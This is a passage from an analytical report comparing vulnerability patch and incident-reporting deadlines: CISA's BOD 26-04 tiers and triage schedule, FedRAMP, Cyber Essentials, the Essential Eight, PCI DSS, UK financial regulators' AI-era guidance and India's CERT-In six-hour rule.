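| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

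"Triage" here means forensic triage, a check on whether somebody has already broken into the system. "Next upgrade" means the agency can wait until its next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, with no limit in days.

Any three of the four bad answers give a three-day deadline. Any two give 14 days, unless they are automation and total impact, which give 60. A KEV listing alone gives 14 days, while exposure or automation alone gives 60. Total impact alone does not shorten the deadline, so an unlisted flaw on an internal system can wait for the next upgrade if attackers cannot automate its exploitation.

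The deadline for some vulnerabilities has become longer. A "high" vulnerability on an exposed system used to have a 30-day limit and now has a 60-day limit if nobody has exploited it, attackers cannot automate it and its impact is partial. CISA intended the longer limit, and announced the directive as a way to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly while deferring work on the rest (CISA, 2026).

### One vulnerability through the table

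Suppose a federal agency runs the same file-transfer server as the insurer in the invented case. Outsiders can reach it from the internet, a malformed upload lets them run any command, and a simple script can do the whole attack. Nobody has yet exploited the flaw, so CISA has not listed it. Three of the four answers are bad, and the agency has three days. Changing one answer at a time gives these deadlines:

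| Change to the original case | Deadline |
|---|---|
| None | 3 days |
| CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog | 3 days + triage |
| The agency takes the server off the internet | 60 days |
| Attackers cannot automate the attack | 14 days |
| The exploit gives only partial control | 14 days |

Disconnecting the server gives the agency 57 more days, a strong incentive to contain the flaw before testing the patch. CISA designed the deadlines to move this way. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, from the law firm Covington, notes that the deadlines change with the facts and that taking a system off the internet can alter them.

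The incentive disappears once CISA lists this flaw. All four answers are then bad, and changing one still leaves three bad answers, so the agency has three days even if it disconnects the server. This is reasonable, because an intruder may have entered before the agency disconnected the server, or may reach it from another machine inside the network.

In the insurer's story, CISA listed the flaw 18 days after the patch, and the break-in came on day 21. Suppose a scan of the agency's systems had detected the flaw on day 1. BOD 19-02 would have required a fix by day 16, five days before the break-in. BOD 22-01 taken alone would have allowed until day 32, 11 days after the break-in. BOD 26-04 would have required a fix by day 4. If an attacker had written the exploit within an hour of the patch, even this newest rule would have left the server open to attack for most of four days.

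BOD 26-04 also requires agencies to keep identifying and labelling every system that outsiders can reach, because a deadline doesn't help with a server the agency has forgotten. Agencies that do not feed this information automatically into CISA's monitoring dashboard must send it every seven days, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). The definition of "publicly exposed" will cause arguments. Beardsley asks whether it covers a system behind a firewall when somebody discovers a zero-day in the firewall but there is no evidence yet that anyone has used it.

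### When the three days begin

The clock starts when CISA adds the vulnerability to the catalog or when the agency finds it on one of its systems, whichever comes first, according to ENKVA's *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026), a newsletter for companies that manage other firms' IT. Weekends count because the deadline is set in calendar days. On Thursday 11 June, the day after it issued the directive, CISA listed a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, which controls mobile devices' access to company systems, and the fix was due that Sunday. On Friday, CISA listed a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft business software, and the fix was due on Monday. Under a rule of three working days, the PeopleSoft fix could have waited until Wednesday.

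In two of that week's entries, attacks began before CISA set the deadline. Attackers were already exploiting the PeopleSoft flaw when Oracle released its patch on 10 June. An agency that applied the patch on the last permitted day did so five days after its release, and longer still after the attacks began. Another flaw, in a LiteSpeed add-on for web-hosting servers, was under attack in May. CISA listed it on 15 June with a three-day deadline of 18 June, at least 18 days after the first known exploitation.

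Some of this delay comes from the checks CISA makes before listing a vulnerability. According to Beardsley in runZero's *From two weeks to three days*, staff had to establish that exploitation had happened, that it mattered to federal interests and that a remedy existed. Requiring stronger proof makes the catalog more reliable but delays every deadline that depends on it. CISA aims to update the catalog within 24 hours of learning of exploitation, but it often learns of it late.

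The directive's stated reason for urgency covers only attacks that come after a patch. CISA writes that attackers' use of AI may narrow the time "between patch release and possible exploitation". In Mandiant's data for 2023, attackers used 70% of the exploited vulnerabilities before a patch was released, and CISA itself had earlier said that 42% of exploited vulnerabilities were in use on the day of disclosure.

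Under the table in BOD 26-04, an unlisted flaw gets a three-day deadline if it is exposed, automatable and total in impact. This is the directive's most important change, because it sets a very short deadline before anybody has exploited the flaw. News reports tended to illustrate the three-day limit with a flaw that meets all four criteria, which makes it sound as though the limit applies only after an attack.

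Based on Mandiant's 2023 figures, a fix applied three days after the patch is released would come after the first attack for roughly 74% to 79% of exploited vulnerabilities, or 12% to 29% if zero-days are excluded. Three days is therefore a good limit for vulnerabilities whose patch is released before the first attack, if attackers remain about as fast as they were in 2023.

The limit does little to address vulnerabilities that have no patch. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that CISA's guidance does not cover these vulnerabilities, or those that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. An agency can disconnect the affected system while it waits for a patch, and may get the 60-day deadline for doing so, but only if it knows about the flaw.

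### Forensic triage and the first 72 hours

A patch prevents further break-ins through a vulnerability but does not remove an intruder who has already used it. BOD 26-04 therefore requires agencies to check for a break-in when a vulnerability is in the KEV catalog, has total impact and is also exposed or automatable. Of the requirements in CISA's three directives, this one best fits fast attackers, because the faster they exploit a vulnerability, the more systems they will have entered before agencies apply the patch.

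CISA's implementation guidance recommends a schedule, which Inside Privacy sets out. The hours count from the moment CISA adds the vulnerability to the catalog:

| Hours after listing | Recommended work |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Decide whether the flaw needs triage; if so, call in the response team and set up communications outside the suspect network |
| 2–24 | Save evidence that would vanish when a machine is switched off, then install critical patches |
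| 6–24 | Begin containing the affected systems |
| 24–48 | Look for unauthorised access, movement to other systems, hidden ways back in and data gathered for theft |
| 48–72 | Write a report with a timeline, the findings and the next steps |

Agencies collect evidence before patching because restarting a machine erases its memory, including some traces of the intruder. This order leaves the vulnerability open a little longer, but an agency that follows the schedule still installs the patch within a day, well within the binding three-day limit. Under the guidance, agencies should also avoid containing systems so abruptly that they destroy evidence or alert the attacker.

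The schedule is demanding for defenders but still slow for stopping a theft. Somebody has to notice and assess a new catalog entry within two hours, at any time of the week. Yet in the 2025 ransomware case described earlier, the second criminal group began work about 70 minutes after the first infection. If an intruder enters when a vulnerability is listed and works at that speed, containment that starts six hours later will probably come too late to save the data. The triage can still reveal what the intruder took and whether they left a way back in, and 72 hours is quick for that compared with a median dwell time of 14 days.

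IANS Research, which advises corporate security teams, considers the directive vague about what counts as forensic triage. It expects most agencies to search their logs for known signs of an attack, but advises them to prepare for deeper examinations. A log search could miss a patient spy who broke in before the surviving logs begin. The IANS article recommends a forensics course, and its author discloses a connection to that course.

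If an agency patches an exposed, automatable, total-impact flaw on its second day, and CISA has not listed the flaw, the agency also has no duty at that point to look for an attacker who got in on the first day. When writing an exploit took weeks, few attackers could have got in that quickly. If an AI model can write one in an hour, the agency should check anyway.

### What "automatable" means when the attacker has an AI agent

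The decision model defines automation using the kill chain, a standard description of an attack as a series of steps. A vulnerability is automatable if attackers can reliably automate all of the first four steps: reconnaissance (finding targets), weaponization (preparing the exploit), delivery (getting it to the target) and exploitation itself. What the intruder does after breaking in does not affect the classification.

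The definition depends on what attackers can do, so the answer can change even if the vulnerability doesn't. Suppose an exploit works only after a skilled person has studied the target's version and settings and adjusted the code. A few years ago, an analyst would reasonably have answered "no", because that person has to repeat the work for every victim. An AI agent, meaning a model that can run commands, read the results and try again, may be able to make those adjustments itself. The answer could now change for flaws like the Fortinet one that took attackers nearly three months to exploit in 2023. It would still be "no" for a flaw that requires someone to plug a device into the machine.

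The meaning of "reliably" is also open to dispute. If a conventional script exploits a vulnerability only one time in five, an analyst could fairly call the exploitation hard to automate. But an agent with the same success rate may be good enough for a criminal who can run it against a thousand servers at little cost.

Answering "yes" instead of "no" to whether attackers can automate a flaw shortens the deadline in six of the eight possible cases. For unlisted flaws on exposed systems, the deadline drops from 14 days to three if the impact is total, and from 60 days to 14 if it is partial. For unlisted flaws on internal systems, it moves from the next upgrade to 60 days. The "next upgrade" tier contains only flaws that attackers cannot automate, so it would be empty if agencies had to answer "yes" for every flaw.

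CISA states in the directive that it publishes KEV status, automation and impact for every CVE through services such as its Vulnrichment program. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity disputes this in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, writing that only 45.8% of CVEs have CISA's ratings, which leaves agencies to judge automation and impact for the rest. VulnCheck sells its own ratings, with a claimed coverage of 90%, so it benefits if agencies find CISA's inadequate. Even if CISA rated every CVE, somebody would need to review the old ratings as AI agents improve, because attackers may become able to automate attacks that were rated "no" for automation in 2024.

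### Cloud providers must assume the worst

FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, addressed this uncertainty in a notice published six days after the directive. Cloud providers must assume that an exploit can be automated unless they have evidence to the contrary (FedRAMP, 2026), so a missing or outdated rating leads to faster work. CISA's directive only asks agencies to evaluate whether an exploit can be automated, so an agency that treats an unrated flaw as hard to automate gets more time.

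Before the new rules, most certified cloud services scanned for vulnerabilities once a month, which FedRAMP now calls insufficient. If a provider scans every 30 days and CISA lists a flaw at a random point between scans, a three-day deadline will pass before the next scan nine times out of ten. The new rules require providers to detect and evaluate vulnerabilities continually, according to how exposed and exploitable they are.

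FedRAMP gives providers more room to contain a flaw than a plain order to patch would. If a provider reduces the danger until attackers can no longer automate the exploit or reach the flaw from the internet, it does not need to fix the flaw fully straight away. Providers must fix vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog by CISA's deadlines unless there are valid technical reasons why they cannot.

The rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, the same day as the directive's timetable. FedRAMP had planned to require them from 1 June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Providers that are not ready can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, which FedRAMP will disclose to all agencies. After that date, they lose their certification. FedRAMP had proposed the new approach in August 2025 and moved the date forward to match CISA's directive. It did not give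 AI as the reason for the change.

IANS Research notes that agencies are responsible for meeting the deadlines on cloud services whether or not FedRAMP has certified those services, and complains that this undercuts much of the reason for certification. FedRAMP responds that it has confirmed with CISA that a provider following the new rules will meet or exceed the directive's requirements, an assurance that agencies do not have when they use uncertified services.

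### Whether agencies can patch in three days

IANS Research considers the timetable shorter than those of most mature companies, and Wiley Rein calls it "bordering on unrealistic". In CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, Beardsley predicts that three-day deadlines will be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. These doubts are understandable because organisations in general have taken a median of 43 days to fix KEV vulnerabilities, counting only the ones they fixed.

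CISA replies that agencies can find the time by postponing less urgent work. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that at one large agency only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day tier, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. CISA also discussed the new limits with several agencies beforehand and gave all agencies 180 days to prepare.

Agencies have spent effort on vulnerabilities that no attacker would ever use, so a rule that lets them stop should free some staff. But the figures come from one agency, and they count vulnerabilities, which can take very different amounts of work to fix. One flaw in software that runs on 5,000 machines may take longer to fix than 50 flaws on a single server.

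The 1% figure is also compatible with Beardsley's forecast of frequent deadlines. A team that gets several three-day deadlines in most weeks would be patching urgently nearly all the time, even if each deadline involved only a tiny share of its vulnerabilities. CISA had set 31 such deadlines in the catalog's history before the directive, and it set four more between 11 and 16 June, although one busy week proves little.

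Beattie and colleagues found that many faulty patches from around 2000 went undetected for weeks, so an agency that always patches within three days will install some before anyone discovers the fault. CISA will remove an entry from the catalog if its patch causes more trouble than the vulnerability would, but only after someone has had that trouble. Three days can still be the right limit for the worst vulnerabilities, because software makers may test patches better than they did 25 years ago and a bad patch is usually easier to recover from than a theft.

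The 60% is the weaker part of CISA's case, because a flaw can wait for an upgrade only if attackers cannot automate its exploitation. At least 60% of the vulnerabilities at the agency Butera described must therefore have counted as hard to automate. If AI agents make them automatable, or if CISA adopts FedRAMP's default, they would all move into the 60-day tier, and the agency would have to fix them with the same staff it had planned to use on the urgent 1%.

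Agencies' past compliance also gives some reason for caution. In 2019, BOD 19-02 required agencies to stop blocking the addresses from which CISA scans their systems. According to IANS Research, many were still blocking them in June 2026, and the new directive requires them to stop immediately.

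## Patch deadlines for private organisations

CISA's directives bind only US civilian agencies. A private company's patch deadline usually comes from a security certificate that its customers ask for, from a contract or from a regulator. Three widely used schemes give companies 48 hours, 14 days or a month to fix a critical flaw. The UK's financial regulators share CISA's concern that attacks are getting faster, but have chosen not to set a fixed number of days.

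Cyber Essentials is a British government-backed certificate of basic security. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes the requirements, and a company called IASME runs the scheme. The Essential Eight is a set of security measures from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence and cyber security agency. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's standard for businesses that store, process or transmit card data.

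| | Cyber Essentials | Essential Eight | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest deadline | 14 days | 48 hours | One month |
| Trigger | Vendor calls the flaw "critical" or "high risk", its CVSS score is 7 or above, or the vendor gives no severity | Vendor rates the flaw critical, or a working exploit exists | The organisation itself ranks the flaw as critical |
| Start event | Release of the fix | Release of the fix | Release of the fix |
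| Systems covered | Devices, software and cloud services that use the internet | Online services, internet-facing servers and network devices | Systems that handle card data or connect to those that do |
| Other flaws | 14 days recommended | Two weeks or one month | The organisation decides |
| Penalty | No certificate | None, unless a government, regulator or contract adds one | Depends on contracts with card companies and banks |

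All three deadlines start when the vendor releases a fix, so a company has no deadline for a zero-day until a fix exists. Unlike a US federal agency under BOD 26-04, a company gets no extra time if it discovers late that it runs the affected software.

### Cyber Essentials: 14 days

NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), version 3.3 of the requirements, justifies the 14-day deadline on the grounds that a longer period would be a serious security risk and a shorter one might not be practical. NCSC gives no figures for either claim. The claim about practicality concerns defenders and may well be right for a small firm. The claim about risk assumes that attackers work at human pace, because serious danger can begin at day 14 only if most attackers need about that long.

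The 14-day deadline applies based on a flaw's severity, regardless of whether anyone is exploiting it. A vulnerability with a CVSS score of 6.5 has no binding deadline, even if criminals are exploiting it widely, unless the vendor rates it high risk. Under NCSC's rules, if the vendor gives no severity, the company must treat the flaw as serious and patch it within 14 days. If a bundle of fixes covers even one serious flaw, the deadline applies to the whole bundle. Companies must also turn on automatic updates where possible, which will often patch ordinary laptops well before the deadline.

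The insurer would have broken this rule, since its forgotten server accepted connections from the internet. But Cyber Essentials doesn't separately require companies to keep an inventory of equipment, although the NCSC calls keeping one a core security function. A company can therefore certify in good faith that it patches everything within 14 days, even though it has forgotten a machine.

The 2025 revision made the deadline easier to meet. As IASME explains, it replaced "patches and updates" with "vulnerability fixes", which also covers configuration changes, registry fixes and scripts from the vendor. A vendor can sometimes publish a setting that disables the vulnerable feature before it finishes a patch. But the vendor must approve the fix, so a company's own workaround does not count.

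Since April 2026, a company that misses the 14-day deadline fails automatically, according to TechRadar's *Avoiding the auto-fail under cyber essentials' new rules*. Claranet (2026), an IT services company, notes that assessors previously had some flexibility because they could record the lapse as a "major non-compliance". By keeping the 14-day limit and enforcing it more strictly, the NCSC may have done more good than it would have by shortening the limit and keeping the old penalty. If organisations typically take 43 days to fix the exploited flaws they do fix, getting them to 14 days would remove about a month of exposure, whereas a seven-day limit that most of them ignored would remove very little.

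### The Essential Eight: 48 hours

ASD said it tightened its schedule in November 2023 because of its own assessment of the average time attackers took to exploit vulnerabilities, but it did not publish that average (Australian Signals Directorate, 2023). Mandiant's figure for that year was five days, so a 48-hour deadline would have left some margin for the typical flaw that attackers began exploiting after the patch was released.

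Before the change, the 48-hour limit applied only when an exploit existed. ASD extended it to any flaw that the vendor rates critical, such as one that lets an outsider run code without any action by a user. This was an important improvement because a company may learn of an exploit days after attackers start using it, while the vendor's rating usually comes with the patch.

The exploit trigger is still awkward because both the 48-hour and two-week limits run from release, as shown in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), which sets out the requirements in full. If a vendor rates a flaw as non-critical and a working exploit appears on day 5, the company's two-week deadline is replaced by a 48-hour deadline that passed three days earlier. ASD presumably wants the company to patch within 48 hours of the exploit appearing, but the wording doesn't provide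 for that.

If AI models can turn most patches into exploits within hours, the two start dates will nearly coincide and this problem will shrink. The two-week tier would also cover fewer flaws, because it applies only when "no working exploits exist". Companies would then have to fix almost every flaw in an online service within 48 hours. A company that relies on public exploit lists might not notice that the shorter deadline applies, since an attacker's private exploit also counts as a working one.

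To make room for the faster work, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) relaxed other deadlines. At the two higher maturity levels, the deadline for patching operating systems on workstations and internal servers went from two weeks to a month, and scans of those machines went from weekly to fortnightly. CISA made a similar trade-off in 2026. The longer limit is safe only if intruders seldom get inside or spread slowly once they do. ASD's *Patching applications and operating systems* (2025) makes an exception for organisations in high-threat environments, advising them to fix critical or exploited flaws on internal machines within 48 hours too.

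The maturity levels depend on how hard attackers are willing to work. Level One is meant to counter attackers who use widely available tools against any victim they can find, Level Two those who invest more time in a target, and Level Three those who adapt their methods and quickly use newly public exploits. According to ZDNET's *Australia directs businesses to apply critical security patches faster*, Level One usually suits small and midsize businesses, Level Two large enterprises, and Level Three critical infrastructure and organisations under high threat.

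This assumption is about how much effort an attack takes people, rather than how many days. If software can adapt the attack to its target, an ordinary criminal can attack a small business in a way that only a skilled team would have attacked a power company. The main 48-hour rule applies at every level, so small businesses already have that protection. The 48-hour rule for firmware and drivers, the low-level software that runs hardware, applies only at Level Three.

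Organisations do not need a certificate for the Essential Eight, although a government directive, a regulator or a contract can require an independent assessment. They may make exceptions and still pass an assessment if they document and approve the exceptions, add other protections and review them regularly. This makes a 48-hour limit workable for a hospital that cannot restart a machine during surgery, but an assessor must judge whether the other protections are good enough.

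Compliance has been poor. Virtuelle Group, an Australian IT company, reports that 25% of entities reached Level Two before the 2023 tightening, 15% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. These are probably federal government bodies, for which that level is mandatory. The drop doesn't prove that 48 hours is too short. An organisation has to meet all eight measures to reach a level, and ASD toughened the rules on logging in at the same time, so some may have patched on time but failed on passwords.

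### PCI DSS: one month

The current payment card standard, version 4.0.1, requires companies to install patches for critical vulnerabilities within one month of release, according to WithPCI's unofficial copy, *Requirement 6.3.3*. They must install all other patches within a time that fits their own assessment of the risk.

The company also decides which vulnerabilities are critical, using a ranking process that the standard requires. A retailer that ranks a flaw one step below critical can give itself two months to patch it. An assessor can challenge the ranking, but the retailer has a reason to rank the flaw low if patching means closing its tills for an evening.

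The requirement gives no reason for the one-month limit. It may have been chosen because many vendors release updates monthly, so a company can install one batch before the next arrives, but this is a guess. In 2024, the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the standard, narrowed the rule. PCI SSC's *Just published PCI DSS v4.0.1* reports a return to older wording that applies the 30-day limit only to critical vulnerabilities, whereas version 4.0 had applied it more widely. The change came a few months after ASD had cited faster exploitation as a reason to tighten its own deadlines.

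### When an exploit appears on day one

Suppose the vendor of the insurer's file-transfer server releases a patch on day 0 and a working exploit appears on day 1. A company that patches at the deadline will be exposed to that exploit for one day under the Essential Eight, 13 days under Cyber Essentials and 29 days under PCI DSS, counting a month as 30 days.

How much those days matter depends on how quickly attackers get round to a given server. If the chance of an attack on any one day is p, the chance of at least one attack in d days is

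1 − (1 − p)^d

The formula assumes that the daily chance stays the same. With three invented values of p, it gives these results:

| Daily chance of attack | Essential Eight (1 day) | Cyber Essentials (13 days) | PCI DSS (29 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 12% | 25% |
| 5% | 5% | 49% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |

When attackers work through their targets slowly, a 14-day deadline is clearly better than a one-month deadline. When they reach half of all exposed servers every day, a company on either deadline will almost certainly be attacked before it patches. Even a 48-hour deadline only halves the risk at that speed, so the company would need to patch or disconnect the server within hours.

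Mandiant's data for 2023 include 41 vulnerabilities that attackers first exploited after the patch was released. A 48-hour patch deadline would have been too late for between five and 12 of them, a 14-day deadline for between 12 and 23, and a one-month deadline for 23.

### Guidance without a number in UK finance

On 15 May 2026, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury published a joint statement on the most capable AI models, as the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow recorded. In the text on the FCA website, they wrote that the models' cyber capabilities already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and at greater speed and lower cost.

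The authorities want firms to assess and fix vulnerabilities "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", with automation where appropriate. They say firms should also be ready for outsiders to discover large numbers of flaws in their software, and should consider AI-enabled defences that can keep up with AI-driven attacks. The authorities did not say how quickly a firm should patch, but they told firms to limit the operational risks of faster patching, since a hurried patch can cause an outage. According to a footnote, the statement is not intended to introduce new expectations.

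By October the FCA was warning that firms' existing controls could not keep up with the risks from AI (Hodge, 2026, *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*). On 19 November, the FCA, the Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, published more detailed advice in the form of "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk.

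Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that the regulators think advanced AI can let attackers exploit vulnerabilities within hours or days, rather than the weeks or months they used to need. The regulators therefore want firms to replace periodic patching with exposure management, which means continuously looking for anything an attacker could use, including known flaws, wrong settings and other gaps. They want firms to start with the systems that outsiders can reach and work inwards.

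For the insurer, this would have meant checking daily what an outsider could see on its network. It would probably have found the forgotten third server long before the patch came out. A continuous search reduces the delay before patching starts, which a shorter deadline alone does not do.

To speed up patching too, the regulators encourage automating it where feasible. They particularly favour hot patching, which installs the fix without interrupting service. This removes one of banks' main reasons for waiting, the need for a quiet weekend to restart a payment system. The regulators are more cautious about using AI to find weaknesses. The same model can produce different results when it examines the same system twice, so somebody has to check them.

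The Bank and the FCA also surveyed firms. Of the respondents, 88% expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risk over the next two years, and 64% picked patching and the handling of vulnerabilities as the area where frontier AI had most increased their managers' attention. These answers are encouraging for a regulator, but they cover expectations and management attention, neither of which necessarily shortens the median time to patch.

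The effective practices are not binding or part of the regulators' formal expectations, and the regulators are not formally consulting on them. On the same day, the regulators published separate draft general guidance on cyber resilience, which is open for comment until 26 February 2027. According to *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026), the draft clarifies how existing rules apply to cyber security and adds no new ones. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks, building societies and insurers, but the regulators also want payment firms, electronic money firms and UK investment exchanges to follow it.

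A supervisor therefore cannot penalise a bank just for patching once a month. It would have to show that monthly patching broke an existing rule, such as the requirement to keep important services running through a disruption. The final guidance should make that easier to argue, because it will set out what the regulators think those rules require. The AI practices may influence supervisors' questions, but they have less weight than the guidance.

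The regulators made this choice deliberately. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said that the response "shouldn't always be more rules" and that firms had asked for clarity about what good resilience looks like. Attacks were rising at the time, and firms reported 52% more cyber incidents to the FCA in October 2026 than in May 2025, the previous peak of the last 18 months.

### A fixed number or a principle

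An assessor can check a fixed deadline without knowing much about the company. If a vendor released a critical patch on 1 March and the company installed it on 20 March, the company missed the 14-day deadline. This suits a scheme like Cyber Essentials, which has to assess many small firms that have no security staff. A fixed deadline also helps whoever does the patching, because they can tell a reluctant manager that the company will lose its certificate unless they take the server down this weekend to patch it.

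Somebody has to update a fixed deadline when attackers' behaviour changes. NCSC revised Cyber Essentials in 2025 and 2026 and kept the 14-day deadline both times. The card industry has gone back to an older rule. ASD has shown that a standards body can shorten a deadline in response to evidence about attackers, but it can't do so indefinitely, because many attacks begin before a patch exists.

A principle like "more quickly" does not go out of date in this way. It also lets a bank disconnect a vulnerable server in an hour and take three weeks to test the patch, which is often safer than rushing the patch to meet a deadline. But it is very hard to enforce. A bank that cut its patching time for exploited flaws from 87 days to 80 would be patching more quickly but still far too slowly (87 days is the median that Moody's reported). Without a number, the supervisor may learn that a bank is too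 slow only after a break-in, when any delay looks careless, and the bank can fairly complain that nobody told it what was fast enough.

Supervisors can avoid some of these problems by testing firms. The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The scenario could have an exploit appear two hours after a patch and require each bank to show what it would do that day. A bank with a strong written policy but no staff on call at night would do badly. The test would provide little information about the many smaller firms it does not cover.

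PCI DSS already combines both approaches. A company can follow the one-month rule, or it can design its own controls and show an assessor that they meet the rule's objective. That objective is that attackers cannot compromise the company's systems through a known vulnerability. It has no grace period, so on paper it is much stricter than the one-month rule. Proving that controls meet it also takes far more work, and few shops would attempt it.

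A numerical deadline is probably better for small companies, even when it is somewhat out of date, because a principle such as "continuous exposure management" means little to a firm with one IT employee. A principle can work for large banks because their supervisors can ask detailed questions. It would work better if supervisors asked each bank to set its own time limits for patching exposed systems and then checked the bank's records against those limits.

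### Insurers and the US three-day limit

Insurers could apply a government patch deadline to private firms, because they decide what to ask before they sell a policy. The UK authorities' joint statement gave no deadline but told firms to consider whether they have appropriate insurance, so insurers could end up setting a deadline through their questionnaires.

There is no good evidence yet that insurers have adopted CISA's three-day patch deadline. Two days after CISA issued the directive, Rosanes (2026) wrote in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* that it was likely to reshape how insurers assess patching. Underwriters already ask about patching speed and often refer to government benchmarks. But this was a forecast in the trade press, and Rosanes did not name an insurer that had added the deadline to its application forms or policies.

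Insurers have a reason to care about the systems that CISA put in its fastest tier. Rosanes cites claims data showing that nearly three in four ransomware attacks in 2025 began with a VPN, the equipment that lets staff connect to the office network from elsewhere. One type of device accounted for almost half of all ransomware claims, and the average claim rose 16% to $508,000. An insurer could avoid many losses just by asking how fast an applicant patches that type of device.

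Few companies could meet a strict condition to patch all flaws within three days, so an insurer that insisted on it would lose most of its customers to competitors, or would end up disputing claims from companies that had falsely said they complied. CISA reserves its three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws and does not count the days from the patch's release. An insurer that applied the deadline to all flaws and counted from release would be setting a stricter rule than CISA's.

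## India's six-hour reporting rule and 12-hour patching guidance

Since June 2022, organisations in India have been legally required to report a cyber incident within six hours to CERT-In, the government's Indian Computer Emergency Response Team. The six hours start only when somebody notices the incident. In May 2026 CERT-In also advised organisations to deal with the most dangerous vulnerabilities within 12 hours, a quarter of the time that Australia's Essential Eight allows. This guidance is voluntary, and a firm can follow it by disconnecting a system instead of patching it.

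### What an organisation must report

The reporting rule comes from CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), issued on 28 April and effective 60 days later. That sub-section lets CERT-In demand information from companies and give them orders. The Directions bind service providers, online intermediaries, data centres, companies and government organisations, but not individual citizens. CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022), published in May, explain that "companies" includes sole proprietors and that foreign firms with Indian customers must report too.

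The six hours run from "noticing such incidents or being brought to notice about such incidents", so a phone call from an outsider can start the clock. CERT-In defines an incident as a "real or suspected adverse event", so a suspicion may be enough. However, the Directions do not define noticing. Monitoring software might raise an alert at 2 a.m. that an analyst reads at 9 a.m. If noticing requires a person, the report is due at 3 p.m. If the software's alert counts, the report was due at 8 a.m., an hour before the analyst read the alert.

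The Directions list 20 types of incident, including ransomware and data breaches but also fake mobile apps, hijacked social media accounts and targeted scanning of critical systems. Attackers scan networks constantly, so a large company that took the list literally might have to report several times a day. In the FAQs, CERT-In narrowed the duty to data breaches and leaks, severe incidents on public information infrastructure, large-scale or very frequent intrusions, and incidents that affect people's safety. The FAQs state that they are not a legal document and do not change the law.

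In a first report, organisations may send whatever information they have by email, phone or fax and add the rest "within reasonable time". Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, say that notifications to Indian authorities should include the kinds of data and people affected and the steps taken to limit the harm.

The evidence requirements are more demanding. Organisations must keep logs from all their systems for 180 days and hand them over with the report or when CERT-In orders them to. They must also synchronise their computers' clocks with national time servers or an equally accurate source. CERT-In explains that investigators cannot otherwise reconstruct the order of events in an attack that crossed several companies' systems.

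Whoever notices an incident must report it. If a hospital's IT supplier sees thieves steal the hospital's records from the supplier's server, the supplier must report the theft, and no contract can transfer that duty to the hospital.

The penalty for failing to comply is up to a year in prison, a fine or both. The maximum fine was 100,000 rupees in 2022, about $1,300. ManageEngine, which sells logging software, now lists the maximum as 10 million rupees, a little over $100,000, on its page *Cybersecurity directions from CERT-In*. The increase probably came with amendments to the Act that the IT ministry brought into force on 30 November 2023 (MeitY, 2023). CERT-In said in the FAQs that it would use the penalties only against deliberate non-compliance.

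### Why six hours

India's 2013 rules already required organisations to report incidents "as early as possible to leave scope for action", but set no fixed time limit. In the 2022 Directions, CERT-In said it often lacked the information needed to analyse incidents and coordinate the response. This is a good reason to require reports and logs, but it would justify a 12-hour or 24-hour limit just as well as a six-hour one.

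Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, gave attacker speed as a reason for the six-hour rule. NDTV reported that, when releasing the FAQs, he said the people who commit breaches "can move on very quickly" and that immediate reporting was fundamental to investigation, forensic analysis and awareness of the situation. He also called six hours "very generous" because several other countries had stricter requirements, according to The Quint's *Despite Concerns, India’s Keeping Its New VPN Rules*. Some countries did have stricter requirements, but six hours was still towards the strict end of the limits in the Financial Stability Board's survey.

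The minister's argument is about attackers who leave before investigators arrive, so a rule based on it can allow reporting after the theft. It only needs to bring investigators in before the evidence disappears, for instance before a technician wipes an infected server to get the business running again.

### Industry's request for 72 hours

Accounts differ on how much CERT-In consulted before issuing the Directions. CERT-In says it held discussions with stakeholders in March 2022. *Only 15 entities have complied with India’s new 6-hour reporting rules* (Dissent, 2023) quotes a report by Simon Sharwood of The Register that the rules came without warning. ITI, an American trade body whose members include Google and IBM, wrote to CERT-In within a week of the rules' publication to ask for changes and a wider consultation, according to The Hindu's *Global tech industry body seeks revision in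 India's directive* (2022).

BSA (2022), the software industry's association, argued against the six-hour deadline in a letter of 30 May. It said that during the first 24 to 72 hours, staff do not know which systems the intruder reached or how. Reporting at six hours would take them away from containing the attack and would give CERT-In little more than "something happened". CERT-In would then have to sort through many incomplete and sometimes wrong reports during an emergency. BSA asked for a 72-hour deadline, counted from when the organisation had confirmed both the incident and its severity.

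Changing the event that starts the reporting period could have mattered more than the extra 66 hours. In the invented insurer case, an analyst noticed the theft on the afternoon of day 26, and a manager classified it as major on day 27. The insurer would have to report by the evening of day 26 under the Directions, but would have until day 30 under BSA's proposal. If its managers had needed two weeks to agree on how serious the theft was, it could have reported in the middle of the following month and still met the proposed deadline.

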